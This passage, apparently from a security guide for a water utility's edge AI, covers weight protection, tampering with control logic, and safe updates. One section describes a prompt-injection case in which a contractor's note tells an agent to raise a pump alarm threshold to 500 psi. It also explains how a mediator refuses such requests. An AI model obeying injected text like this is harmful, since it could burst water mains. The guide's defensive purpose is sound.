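| First word of an answer, compared with a simple TEE design | 76.1 to 90.9% less waiting, or about 4 to 11 times as fast | 10.05 times as fast on average |
| First word, second comparison | 5.2 to 28.3% slower than an unprotected model loaded from storage | 2.44 times as fast as an improved TEE design |
| Rest of the answer, compared with no protection | 1.3 to 4.9% slower | 0.57 to 6.29% slower |
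| Other programs on the device | Up to 6.7% slower while the model processes a prompt | Keep 97.2% of their normal speed |

The similar results for TZ-LLM and FlexServe in the first row are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different tests and compared against different simple designs. Wu and colleagues did not run TZ-LLM. They compared FlexServe with an improved TEE design that overlaps loading with calculation and uses the NPU. This is the closest design to TZ-LLM in their tests, so FlexServe is probably faster than TZ-LLM when memory is tight. With no other load on the memory, FlexServe and the improved TEE design took about the same time.

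TZ-LLM's overhead is also higher when compared with an unprotected model that is already in memory, at 2.5 to 3.7 times for short chat prompts. Wang and colleagues consider that comparison unrealistic because few phones can keep eight gigabytes of memory occupied all day, though a gateway that does only one job might be able to.

The two teams disagree about FlexServe's main technique. Wang and colleagues considered such a table for TZ-LLM and rejected it, partly because it slowed ordinary programs by 2.0 per cent on average and by up to 9.8 per cent in their tests. Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.46 per cent, but they switch the protection off when no protected task is running. For a pumping station, either slowdown would be acceptable if the weights were worth protecting.

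A utility cannot buy either system as a finished product. FlexServe had to rely on a volunteer project that had reverse-engineered the NPU, because the manufacturer's software was closed. Neither design covers physical or side-channel attacks. Phone owners may accept that, but a gateway behind a padlock is more exposed to such attacks.

### Splitting a model between the TEE and the ordinary processor

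Before these systems, many researchers tried to save time by protecting only part of the model. They ran the most sensitive layers inside the TEE and the rest outside, where they could use a fast accelerator. A thief who copied the outside part would get an incomplete model.

But the missing part is often easy to replace. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the thief can download the original, fill the gap with its layers, and train the result briefly on some examples. The data passing between the two parts also helps the thief, because it shows the hidden layers' inputs and outputs.

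Some designs disguise the weights stored outside the TEE to prevent this, but a thief can use a public model to undo the disguise. As a simplified example, suppose three weights in the public version are 0.20, 0.50 and −0.10, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.21, 0.49 and −0.10. The developer multiplies them by a secret number, 3, and stores 0.63, 1.47 and −0.30 outside the TEE. A thief who divides these by the public weights gets 3.15, 2.94 and 3.00. These are all close to 3, so the thief can guess the secret number and divide by it to recover the private weights. Real designs use more complicated disguises, but they have the same weakness if the private weights remain close to public ones.

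Wang and colleagues describe a newer design that trains the model so that only the parts without private information run outside the TEE. This counters the attack, but the developer has to change the model, and some weights are still exposed. They also note that many disguises do not work with quantised models, so much of edge AI cannot use them.

Split models also take a lot of work to set up. Nayan and colleagues tested ShadowNet, a design that keeps some layers in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and disguises the others. They had to prepare the model in a particular framework, choose how to disguise the layers, divide the model, generate the weights for the TEE and write two programs to run it. They reproduced the published results in a simulated TEE but could not test the models they had collected from real apps.

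A split design may still suit a model that a company trained from scratch, since there is no public version to compare it with. For a model based on a public one, the utility should ask the supplier whether independent researchers have attacked the design using the public weights. If they haven't, it is safer to assume that the private part can leak.

### Watermarking

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone else's model is a stolen copy. The owner usually trains the model to give unexpected answers to a few secret inputs. For example, a camera vendor might add a small square to 50 pictures of empty streets and train its model to label them all "bicycle". If a rival's camera also labels most of those pictures "bicycle", the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

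*THEMIS* describes a tool meant to let app stores add watermarks to finished models, because many app developers lack the skills to do it themselves. The tool extracts the model from an app, changes some of its weights and puts it back. It succeeded with 327 of 403 real apps (81.14 per cent). In laboratory tests, the watermark worked on more than 80 per cent of the secret inputs for each of three common image models.

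Watermarking does not prevent theft, and it helps only after the owner finds the stolen copy. A vendor whose rivals sell their cameras openly can realistically find one. Watermarking would not help the water utility, because a saboteur who studied the pump-fault model in private would not put it on sale.

This type of watermark is also a backdoor, and anyone who learns the secret mark can exploit it. The utility should ask vendors whether their models contain such watermarks and should not accept one in a model that can stop a pump.

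*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of AI on phones, judges all of these defences to be partial, with drawbacks in speed, security or ease of use. It is almost as critical of the attacks, many of which assume unusually good access to the device. Most organisations therefore have reason to start with the cheap protections and find out who could realistically reach the device before paying for the expensive ones.

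### The Weight Custody Manifest

Sometimes the owner of a model wants to protect it from the customer who runs it. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this situation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying, "WCM protects the model from the customer." In Siddique's example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a company wants an AI agent to search its confidential records on its own computers, while the model's developer wants to let only an approved program use the weights.

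The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, with signed conditions for unlocking them. When the customer's program starts, it requests a one-time challenge from a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key. The program responds with attestation evidence about its software, the processor and, if the conditions require it, the graphics chip. The broker releases the key only if the evidence is valid and recent and matches the conditions, and it encrypts the key so that only this running program can open it. The developer can withdraw access later.

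OPAQUE reports that it ran this process on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration proves much less because, as Pogorelec explains, it runs the broker and the customer's program together on an ordinary computer, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 automated tests also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the graphics chip. Passing them shows that the software follows its own rules, but a developer who wants to know whether the weights are safe on a particular machine has to test that machine.

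Even then, the broker cannot tell whether someone has extracted a key from the hardware. An attacker who opens a processor and steals the key it uses to sign attestation evidence can produce false evidence with a valid signature. Researchers have carried out such physical attacks on these chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem.

WCM is of little use to a pumping station for now. It relies on servers that can isolate and encrypt a whole program's memory, and Wang and colleagues note that mobile devices do not yet have such hardware. A gateway that restarts while its link is down might also be unable to reach the broker, which would leave its model locked. A larger site with its own AI server could consider the standard if a supplier insists on it. The contract should then state what happens if the supplier withdraws access or goes out of business, since the customer could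 suddenly lose a working model.

### Choosing protection for each type of device

The right protection depends on the value of the weights, the hardware and who can get hold of the device. Very small devices have the fewest options. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, obfuscation and some other strong protections are too demanding for microcontrollers, which are very simple computer chips, but these chips can support secure boot and settings that stop outsiders from reading their memory.

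| Device | Sensible protection for the weights | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered sensor with a tiny model | Block memory reading, lock the debug port, use secure boot | Open the chip in a laboratory |
| Gateway or industrial controller with a small private model | Encrypt the model with a key tied to the device; use a TEE if the supplier already supports the runtime there | Copy the weights from memory if there is no TEE, or read the memory chips |
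| Camera with the vendor's model | Leave this to the vendor, but ask about watermarks and about any disguise that prevents inspection | Copy the model's behaviour by showing it thousands of pictures |
| Phone or tablet with a public language model | None for the base weights; remove secrets from the fine-tuning data | Download the same base model legally |
| Phone or tablet with a valuable private language model | Run the whole model in a TEE once products support it; until then, consider keeping it on a server | Use physical or side-channel attacks |
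| On-site AI server with a supplier's valuable model | Memory encryption, keys released after attestation, a locked room | Extract keys from the hardware |

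## Protecting rules, prompts and other control logic

A model produces an output, but other files, such as alarm rules, determine what the device does with it. An attacker who wants a water main to burst may only need to change one number in an alarm rule, without stealing or altering the model that detects pump faults.

### From 150 to 500 psi

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security briefly mentions someone raising an alarm threshold from 150 to 500 psi. Suppose this happened at gateway 217, where the pipes normally run at about 110 psi and start to fail at around 250. Suppose also that technicians can use the gateway's maintenance page to override the threshold during a storm without waiting for a new signed bundle.

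1. An intruder logs in with the maintenance account and sets the override to 500 psi.
2. The next day, a valve further down the pipe jams shut. The pump keeps running, and the pressure climbs to 180 psi.
3. The sensor measures 180 psi correctly. The gateway compares this with 500 and raises no alarm.
4. The pump-fault model looks for signs of damage to the pump. The pump is healthy, so the model correctly reports no fault and the gateway doesn't stop the pump.
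5. The control room receives the true reading, but an operator with 400 stations to watch relies on alarms and probably won't notice one unusual number.
6. At about 250 psi, a pipe splits.

Every check on the model would still pass. The signed rule file would also pass, because the override is stored elsewhere. Signing the whole bundle protects the threshold only if the gateway reads it from the bundle and nowhere else.

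An intruder could also disable the alarm without changing its threshold. Many pressure sensors send a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, and a setting on the receiving device converts it to psi. If the setting maps that current to 0 to 300 psi, 12 milliamps means 150 psi. If the intruder lowers the 300 psi maximum to 90, the same current reads as 45 psi and no reading can exceed 90. The alarm then can't sound, even though its threshold is still the 150 psi that the utility approved.

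### Kinds of control logic

Control logic is spread across several devices, and people with different jobs can change it. Suppose each pumping station also has a PLC that switches the pumps on and off.

| Kind | Example at the utility | Location | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Sound the alarm at 150 psi | Rule file or settings page on the gateway | Engineers, technicians with the maintenance account |
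| Controller programs | Start the pump when the tank is low | The PLC's memory, with a project file on an engineer's computer | Engineers, the installer, anyone who can reach an unprotected PLC |
| Model thresholds | Treat a fault score of 0.9 or more as severe | Settings file next to the model | Whoever trains the model |
| Prompts | Keep every safety warning in the summary | The tablet's app or the vendor's server | The app's developer |
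| Tool permissions | The agent may draft repair orders but not approve them | The agent's settings and the servers it contacts | IT administrators |
| Agent policies | Ask a person after two failed attempts | The agent's code or a policy file | The agent's developer, sometimes through an automatic update |

This division of work can hide the effect of a change. A data scientist who raises the severe-fault threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 may see it as a way to reduce false alarms. The change also lets a damaged pump run longer, and the head of pumping operations may never hear about it. Each item in the table therefore needs an owner who understands its physical effect, even if someone else edits the file.

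### Attacks on controller programs

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, describes how a group linked to Iran has disrupted PLCs at American water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026. The attackers rented servers abroad, installed the manufacturers' programming software and connected to badly configured PLCs over the internet. They copied the project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the control logic. They also falsified the data on operators' screens.

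Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone receiving a warning. At one site, the attackers kept the ladder logic (a controller program drawn like a wiring diagram) that later parts of the process needed, but added instructions that overrode the equipment's safety limits. An attack like this is harder to notice than a crash because the plant can keep running as usual.

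The attackers also changed Add-On Instructions, which are reusable blocks of code. A program may use the same block in many places, so one edit can affect all of them. An engineer who reviews only the main program may see the block's familiar name and miss the change inside it.

In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, another group with Iranian links compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their ladder logic with its own. In Canada, attackers tampered with a fuel tank gauge at an oil and gas company and set off false alarms, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's October 2025 alert. Attackers also manipulated temperature and humidity levels in a farm's grain-drying silo, which could have become dangerous if not caught in time.

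These reports show that attackers already change thresholds and controller programs, but they don't show how often. None of them mentions an attack on an AI model. The FBI says only a few of the 2026 cases caused operational disruption and financial loss.

AI also makes such attacks easier to prepare. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published with four other US agencies in August, describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and write a PLC's memory, settings and ladder logic. The agencies believe the attackers are mostly studying their targets and preparing for later sabotage.

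### Keeping the approved version in place

The utility's first step is to keep a master copy of everything in the table above, including the sensor ranges and the PLC programs. The master copy should change only when the utility approves a change, and at least one copy should be offline. Nightly backups kept for 30 days are not enough, because a month after an intruder changes a program, every remaining backup will contain the altered version. The FBI tells operators to check a backup for malicious logic before restoring it.

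The second step is to require another person's approval for each change. The request should give the old value, the new value, the reason and the physical effect. The approver for an alarm threshold should know what pressure the pipes can take, because a second person who only confirms that the form is complete adds little. Software can also catch obvious mistakes. For example, if the pipes fail at 250 psi, the utility's signing program can reject any alarm threshold above 180 psi, whoever requests it.

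Third, the utility should write-protect the copy on the device. Some PLCs have a physical switch with a "run" position that blocks remote changes to the program. The FBI advises leaving the switch in that position except during an update, and checking the program before switching back, because the switch will also lock in a malicious program. For Siemens controllers, the NSA recommends passwords and the built-in read and write protection levels. On the gateway, the utility can store the rules in a part of the system that ordinary programs can't change, and remove the override from the maintenance page.

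A physical switch requires someone to visit the station for every change. If 12 technicians can each visit five stations a day, updating the PLCs at all 400 stations takes about seven working days. That is probably acceptable for a pump program that changes once a year, but not for a setting that changes every week.

Fourth, the utility should regularly compare each device with the master copy. For files on the gateway it can compare hashes. For a PLC it needs the manufacturer's comparison tool, and the check should include reusable blocks and sensor ranges. The comparison should also cover the values in use, because an override in memory can replace a threshold while the rule file stays unchanged. Comparing stations with one another can also help. The FBI and EPA report that differences in ladder logic across several sites led one organisation to discover in July 2026 that someone had modified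 its project files.

Finally, the utility should log every difference and match it to an approved change. The NSA recommends alerts for changes without a work order and for write commands outside planned maintenance times. Many differences will have innocent causes, but staff should save a copy of the altered program before restoring the approved one, to preserve evidence of what an intruder may have done. The log should be on another machine, where an intruder on the gateway can't delete it.

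How often to compare depends on how much harm a change could do before the next check. A daily comparison could leave the 500 psi threshold in place for almost 24 hours. The gateway can check its own rules every few minutes using almost no computing power, while a monthly check may be enough for the prompt on the engineers' tablets.

### When the device gives false answers

Comparison fails if the device sends back the approved program while running a different one. Rockwell Automation's *Logix Controllers May Allow for Unauthorized Code Injection* (2022) describes a flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10, that makes this possible in many of its PLCs. The programming software keeps the compiled code that the PLC runs separate from the code that an engineer reads, so an attacker can change the compiled code without changing the readable code.

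Claroty, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *Hiding code on Rockwell Automation PLCs* that an engineer would see the process running as expected. The company compares this to Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

In an April 2026 update, Rockwell Automation still listed the flaw as uncorrected but offered workarounds. On newer PLCs with suitable firmware, a comparison tool can check whether the program in the controller matches the one the engineer sent. Owners of other affected models can recompile the program, send it to the PLC again and leave the switch in the run position. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers* reported no known public exploit for the flaw, and the FBI does not say that the attackers in 2026 used it. However, those attackers did change Add-On Instructions, which are vulnerable in every affected model.

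The computer that runs the comparison also has to be trustworthy. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Studio 5000 Logix Designer* describes a related flaw that let an attacker with administrator rights on an engineer's workstation insert code that the user couldn't detect. The utility could reserve one laptop for comparisons and never use it for email or browsing.

On a gateway with a security chip, attestation makes it harder to misreport which program is running, at least for files that the chip measured at start-up. But neither attestation nor comparison can show whether a sensor reading is true. Gateway 217 could run the approved files and still report a false reading of 110 psi because someone has tampered with the sensor's wiring.

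To detect this, the utility needs evidence that doesn't pass through the same device. It could use a second pressure sensor or equipment it already has. If gateway 217 reports steady pressure while the next station along the pipe records a sudden drop, or while the electricity meter shows that the pump has stopped, someone should visit gateway 217's station. This works only if an intruder can't alter both sources with the same login.

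### Hostile instructions in incoming data

Prompts need all of the protections above, but those protections leave a large gap because they don't stop an attacker from putting instructions in the data an agent reads. Suppose the AI agent on gateway 217 has a signed prompt with instructions to read the logs and draft repair orders. The logs include notes that contractors type into a maintenance form. An attacker with access to the form writes that the pressure sensor is faulty and that whoever reads the note should raise the alarm threshold to 500 psi.

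The signature on the prompt is still valid because nobody has changed the prompt. But the language model receives the prompt and the note together as text and cannot reliably treat the prompt as instructions and the note as information, so it may follow the note. This is called prompt injection, and Microsoft advises organisations to assume that it will happen.

Signing the logs as well wouldn't solve the problem, because the note really did come from the utility's own maintenance form. Filters that look for suspicious wording may catch some attacks, but an attacker can rephrase the note until it gets through. The utility therefore has to limit what the agent can do after it has read hostile text.

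### A mediator between the model and the pump

Microsoft's answer is a deterministic mediator, an ordinary program outside the model that decides whether to carry out the model's requests. "Deterministic" means that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same decision. The mediator allows only listed actions with values in set ranges, and it limits how often they can run. It also controls the credentials, so the model can't send commands directly.

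Suppose the utility extends its trial and lets the agent adjust pump speed to save electricity. A cautious utility might never let a language model do this, but the example shows what a mediator can do. Its policy might look like this:

| Request | Permitted values | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Station 217 only | 60 an hour |
| Set pump speed | Pump 1 at station 217; 60 to 90 per cent of full speed; steps of up to 5 percentage points | 4 an hour |
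| Draft a repair order | Up to $2,000; a person must approve it | 5 a day |
| Anything else | None | None |

At 2 a.m., when people use little water, the agent asks to lower pump 1's speed from 80 to 76 per cent. The mediator finds the action on the list and checks that the request is for the right pump. The new speed is between 60 and 90 per cent, the step is only 4 percentage points, and this is the agent's second such request in an hour. The mediator obtains a credential for this one command and keeps it hidden from the agent. It then sends the command to the PLC and logs the result.

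Later, the agent reads the hostile note and asks to set the alarm threshold to 500 psi. The list contains no action for changing thresholds, so the mediator refuses, releases no credential and alerts the control room. It can do this without detecting the attack or determining why the agent made the request. It would also refuse a request to set the pump to 30 per cent, because that value is out of range.

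The mediator helps less when each request is acceptable but their combined effect is not. An agent that follows a hostile note could lower the pump's speed from 90 to 60 per cent in six steps of 5 points. At four requests an hour, this could take little more than an hour. A pump's pressure is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, so the pressure would fall by more than half. Firefighters using the hydrants could run short of water.

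The utility could add a rule that forbids lower speeds when the pressure is below 80 psi. That would catch this case, provided the pressure reading is correct. But engineers can't list every dangerous combination of conditions in advance. For example, stopping one pump is normally harmless, but not while the other is dismantled for maintenance. Microsoft accepts this limit and calls for independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour when an action could have severe or irreversible consequences.

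The mediator's policy is also control logic, so it needs a master copy, a second approver and regular comparison with that copy. Microsoft suggests protecting and attesting the mediator and its credentials. If the mediator runs on the gateway, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to replace it or send commands directly to the PLC. It would be safer to run the mediator on a separate small computer and have the PLC accept commands only from that computer.

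Microsoft describes the design but reports no test of it, and how well it works will depend on the policy. The case for it is still strong because the check for a listed action works the same way however persuasive the hostile text is. The design would also suit the pump-fault model, which reads no text but can be wrong. For instance, a limit of one automatic stop per hour would keep a faulty model from switching a pump on and off until the motor overheats.

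### Interlocks that don't depend on the AI

An interlock blocks a dangerous action even if the model, the gateway and the mediator all fail. At station 217, it could be a mechanical pressure switch on the pipe, wired into the pump's power supply and set to 200 psi. In the earlier example, the intruder raises the alarm threshold to 500 psi and the valve jams. When the pressure reaches 200 psi, the switch cuts power to the pump, so the pipe doesn't burst even though the gateway's alarm never sounds.

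The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends examining every point where edge AI affects physical equipment, working out the worst outcome, and checking for a safe fallback that doesn't rely on the AI. Where there is none, it suggests emergency stops, valves that spring back to a safe position, or similar devices. Shutdown controls should work independently of the AI, and staff should test them regularly.

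Some interlocks depend on software. Many plants use safety controllers, which are PLCs built to high reliability standards, and attackers can reach them if they share a network with other systems. The NSA's list of targeted Siemens models includes safety controllers, and the Rockwell flaw affects the company's GuardLogix safety range. A mechanical switch is much cruder, but nobody can change its setting remotely. For a simple limit such as maximum pressure, the switch seems the better choice.

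Engineers also have to decide which state is safe. Stopping the pump is right when the pressure is too high, but at a sewage station it can flood a street, so the safer response may be to start a second pump and call someone. If the switch always turned the pump off, an attacker could easily cause a flood by triggering it.

### Conventional automation and manual control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, international guidance from December 2025, covers what should happen when the AI can't be trusted. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision,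 and they want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

Human oversight works well for slow decisions, such as whether to replace a pump next month. It is less reliable when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. An operator who has 20 seconds to approve a pump stop will probably either approve it without thinking or respond too late. Fast decisions need automatic limits, and people can review the decisions afterwards.

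For a fleet, returning to conventional automation matters more than manual control, because the utility's 12 technicians can't run 400 stations by hand. A PLC with a simple program can start a pump when the tank is low and stop it when the tank is full, without the gateway. The station will use more electricity and give no early warning of pump faults, but it will still supply water. The utility should decide in advance when to change over to the PLC, for example after a failed integrity check or three wrong fault reports in a week, and fit a switch that disconnects the gateway from the pumps.

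Manual control is still necessary in case the PLC fails too, as some water utilities found in July 2026.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other sources, including vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. A technician at station 217 could read the dial on the pipe, listen to the pump and compare both with the gateway's report. Practicing twice a year would also show whether the dial still works.

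### Slower changes and false stops

Two-person approval delays good changes as well as bad ones. If a storm raises the pressure at 2 a.m. and the second approver is asleep, the control room may get hundreds of useless alarms. Staff who find the process too slow will look for ways around it, such as sharing a password or leaving a PLC's switch set to allow remote changes.

An emergency procedure can reduce this problem. One on-call engineer could raise the alarm threshold to at most 170 psi for 24 hours, after which the gateway automatically resets it to 150 psi. A second person would review the change in the morning. An intruder who stole the engineer's login could then make only a small, temporary change. The full procedure makes sense for changes to anything that can stop a pump or silence an alarm, while a colleague's quick review is enough for changes to a prompt used only to summarise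 notes.

False stops are the other main drawback. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that mistaken alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, who may then make errors. They advise comparing the number of false alarms with that of real events. Suppose each of the 400 stations has a severe pump fault once every two years, and the pump-fault model wrongly stops each station's pump once a year. That makes 200 real faults and 400 false stops a year, so even if the model catches every fault, two out of three stops are false.

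The utility could require a second sensor to confirm the fault before the pump stops. Suppose this prevents 360 of the false stops but misses 20 real faults. If a false stop costs $300 in staff time and a missed fault costs $5,000 in repairs, the change saves $108,000 and costs $100,000, not counting the sensors. On these invented figures, the change is hardly worth making, and slightly higher repair costs would turn the saving into a loss.

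The mechanical pressure switch should stop the pump without waiting for confirmation, because a burst main is far worse than a brief stop. Its threshold should also be some way above normal operating pressure. At 120 psi, it would stop the pump after every small surge, and a tired technician would eventually bypass it. At 200 psi, it should almost never trip by accident and still leave a margin before the pipes start to fail at around 250 psi.

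## Updating, monitoring and retiring devices

A gateway may stay in service for 15 years, but nearly all of its software will change in that time. Researchers will find flaws in the runtime, the utility will retrain the pump-fault model, and engineers will adjust the alarm rules. Each update has to reach 400 unattended stations, so a bad one could stop more gateways than most attackers could.

### Releasing the model, runtime and rules as one set

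The signed bundle keeps the model and rule file together but doesn't include the runtime, and changing the runtime alone can also cause problems. A newer runtime may round a quantised model's calculations slightly differently, which could raise a fault score from 0.899 to 0.901 and cross the 0.9 threshold for stopping a pump. An older runtime may fail to load a new model because it lacks an operation the model needs. If three versions each of the model, runtime and rule file are in circulation, there are 27 possible combinations, and staff have probably tested only three.

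The utility should therefore test and release the model, runtime and rule file together as a numbered set with its own AIBOM. Suppose the fleet runs set 41, and set 42 contains pump-fault model 3.3, a newer runtime and rule file 15.

### From release to confirmation

1. Two people approve set 42, sign it with the offline key and copy it to the update server.
2. The server offers the set to a small group of gateways.
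3. Each gateway verifies the signature, checks that the set suits its hardware and rejects it if its number is lower than the current one.
4. The gateway writes the set to a spare area of its storage while set 41 keeps running, then checks the hashes.
5. At a quiet time, it restarts from the spare area.
6. It reads its sensors and runs the model on 20 stored readings with known answers. If this health check fails or the program freezes, a timer restarts the gateway with set 41.
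7. If the check succeeds, the gateway raises its version counter and reports the new number to the server.

The counter is necessary because the signatures on old sets remain valid. Without it, an intruder on the update server could send set 38, which the utility signed before anyone knew of a flaw in that set's runtime. The gateway should keep the counter in its security chip, where restoring an old copy of the storage won't reset it. It should raise the counter only after the health check, because raising it earlier would prevent a return to set 41. After that, it can replace the old set with a second copy of set 42.

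If staff discover a fault a week later, they can't resend set 41. They have to sign its contents as set 43, which takes little time and gives them a reason to check those contents for known flaws first.

The health check should also cover the link to the server, because nobody can remotely repair a gateway after an update disables its modem. But a gateway that requires immediate contact may undo a good update during an ordinary outage. Allowing 24 hours for contact is a reasonable compromise.

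The utility could send the set to 4 gateways, then to 40, 130 and finally all 400. Suppose the update fails on 1 gateway in 50, at random. The chance that a group shows no failure is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each gateway:

| Gateways updated so far | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 40 | 45% |
| 130 | 7% |

The first four stations will reveal only a common fault, so they should include every type of circuit board and at least one station with a poor link. Updating in stages also delays security fixes. If each stage takes a week, the last stations wait three weeks, which is too long for a serious flaw.

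### TUF, Uptane and SUIT

The Update Framework (TUF) is a free design for update systems that limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, it divides signing among four roles, each of which can require signatures from several keys. The utility could arrange them like this:

| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the key | What a thief with only this key could do |
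|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys | In a safe, split among three people, two of whom must sign | Nothing without a second person's key |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the released files | In a safe | Sign a malicious set, which gateways would reject without the next two signatures |
| Snapshot | The list of current file lists, so that nobody can mix files from different dates | In a safe | Nothing without the timestamp key |
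| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | On the update server | Hide a new release until the other signed lists expire |

The server re-signs the timestamp file frequently, and each copy soon expires, so a gateway that receives only old copies can detect that someone is withholding updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signal "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a narrow threat. The signal is probably worth having in a fleet that can go months without a visit, but an expired timestamp should block new updates without stopping the running model. A technician who updates an offline gateway from a memory stick also needs a timestamp file from that morning.

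TUF protects a fleet only if the software implements it correctly. Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ* describes faulty rollback checks in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, that let an attacker install older software.

Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. An image repository holds all the approved files, signed with offline keys, and Uptane adds a director repository that specifies which of them each vehicle should install. An intruder who takes over the director can choose the wrong file for a vehicle but can't introduce a new one. One computer in the vehicle downloads the updates and passes them to the others, some of which are too simple to do every check. The utility could use a director to run its staged rollout, with each gateway passing updates to the battery-powered sensors at its station.

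The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, developed SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), a manifest format for devices with little memory. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a manifest that contains installation instructions as well as hashes. These instructions can make a device check its model number, copy a file to the spare area or try another option if a step fails. The device must be able to resume or repeat the update after a power cut. If a device supports "Component Sets", groups of parts that must change together, it should check that one update covers every part of the set.

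In September 2026, SUIT was still awaiting publication as a standard because its editors had not received a document it refers to, according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*. A buyer can ask for SUIT support but should also ask which draft the product follows. The utility would do best to look for an update product based on TUF for its gateways, while SUIT makes more sense for the sensors.

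### What a gateway should report

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends collecting information about the AI as well as ordinary security data such as logins and connection failures. If the pump-fault model scores one reading a minute, gateway 217's report could cover:

| Signal | Normal value | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model, runtime and rule file | Match the approved set | A failed update, an unrecorded repair or tampering |
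| Attestation result | Matches an approved state | Altered software, or an update that staff forgot to add to the approved list |
| Inference count | 1,440 a day | A frozen program if it falls; someone querying the model to copy it if it jumps |
| Confidence | Average fault score of 0.10 | A failing pump or one of the causes of drift |
| Sensor health | Readings in range, with small variations | A stuck sensor, a loose wire or a false signal |
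| Actions taken | No pump stops on most days | A real fault, a faulty model or an intruder |

During an outage, the gateway should sign and store its records, then send them when the link returns. Hourly summaries of 500 bytes each take up only 360 kilobytes a month, so even a small gateway can keep a year of them. Each record should have a number and the hash of the previous one, so that the server can detect missing or altered records. An intruder who can use the gateway's signing key could still rewrite everything since the last contact. The server should also raise an alert when reports stop arriving, because an intruder may find it easier to silence a gateway than to falsify its reports.

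Too many alerts can make monitoring ineffective. If the server checks five signals from each of 400 gateways every day, a false alarm rate of 1 in 400 across those 2,000 checks would produce five false alerts a day, enough for staff to start ignoring them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises acting immediately on serious events, such as a failed integrity check, and reviewing smaller anomalies later. Some responses have to work without the server. For example, the gateway could stop sending commands to the pump when its own integrity check fails.

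### A worn sensor, a changed world or tampering

Suppose gateway 217's average fault score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 over six weeks. The pump may be developing a fault, so a technician should examine it first. If the pump is healthy, the output has drifted. The cause could be a worn vibration sensor or a change in conditions since the model was trained, for instance if the utility fitted a different type of pump. Someone may also have tampered with the gateway or its inputs.

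| Check | Worn sensor | Changed conditions | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and attestation | Match | Match | May differ |
| Run the stored readings through a clean copy of the set | Same scores | Same scores | Different scores if someone altered the model, runtime or settings |
| Measure with a portable instrument | Disagrees with the sensor | Agrees | Disagrees if someone altered the signal |
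| Compare similar stations | Normal | Often show the same drift | Normal, unless the attacker reached them too |
| Look at the timing | Usually gradual | Follows a season, repair or new equipment | Often sudden, though a careful attacker can be slow |

The clean-copy test is the most useful first test because staff can do it from the workshop. If the scores match, the cause is in the readings, and someone has to visit the station. Staff can't distinguish a worn sensor from a falsified signal remotely, so the technician should inspect the wiring and fit a new sensor. If the new sensor agrees with the portable instrument, the old one was probably worn. If they still disagree, something between the sensor and the gateway is changing the signal.

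A new model is needed only when conditions have changed. If staff retrain a model on readings from a worn sensor or a tampered wire, it will learn to treat false readings as normal.

### A flaw in the inference runtime

Suppose set 42 has reached 130 gateways when, at nine on a Monday morning, researchers announce a serious flaw in its runtime. A specially made sensor reading can make the runtime execute an attacker's code. Staff search the AIBOMs and find the flawed runtime version in set 42 but not in set 41. The register shows which gateways downloaded set 42, and 20 of them are offline. The list includes gateways that lost their link before confirming the installation, because they may be running set 42.

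Staff isolate the 110 connected gateways by letting them reach only the update server and the server that collects readings. The control room marks the gateways' readings as unverified and compares them with those from neighbouring stations. Staff also copy the gateways' logs, since a restart could destroy evidence of a break-in.

To fall back, the server orders the 110 gateways to stop sending commands to the pumps, and the PLCs take over with their simple programs. An intruder who already controls a gateway could make it ignore the order, so at the stations where a wrong command would do the most harm, technicians also turn the switch that disconnects the gateway from the pumps.

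**Patching.** The runtime's developers have published a fixed version, but it needs at least a night of testing with model 3.3. Set 41 is still running at 270 stations without trouble, so staff check it for other known flaws and sign its contents again as set 43. Four gateways get set 43 on Monday afternoon, and the other 106 get it on Tuesday morning. The fixed runtime can go out later as set 44, in the normal stages. If set 41 also had a serious flaw, the utility would have to keep the gateways isolated until the fixed runtime was ready.

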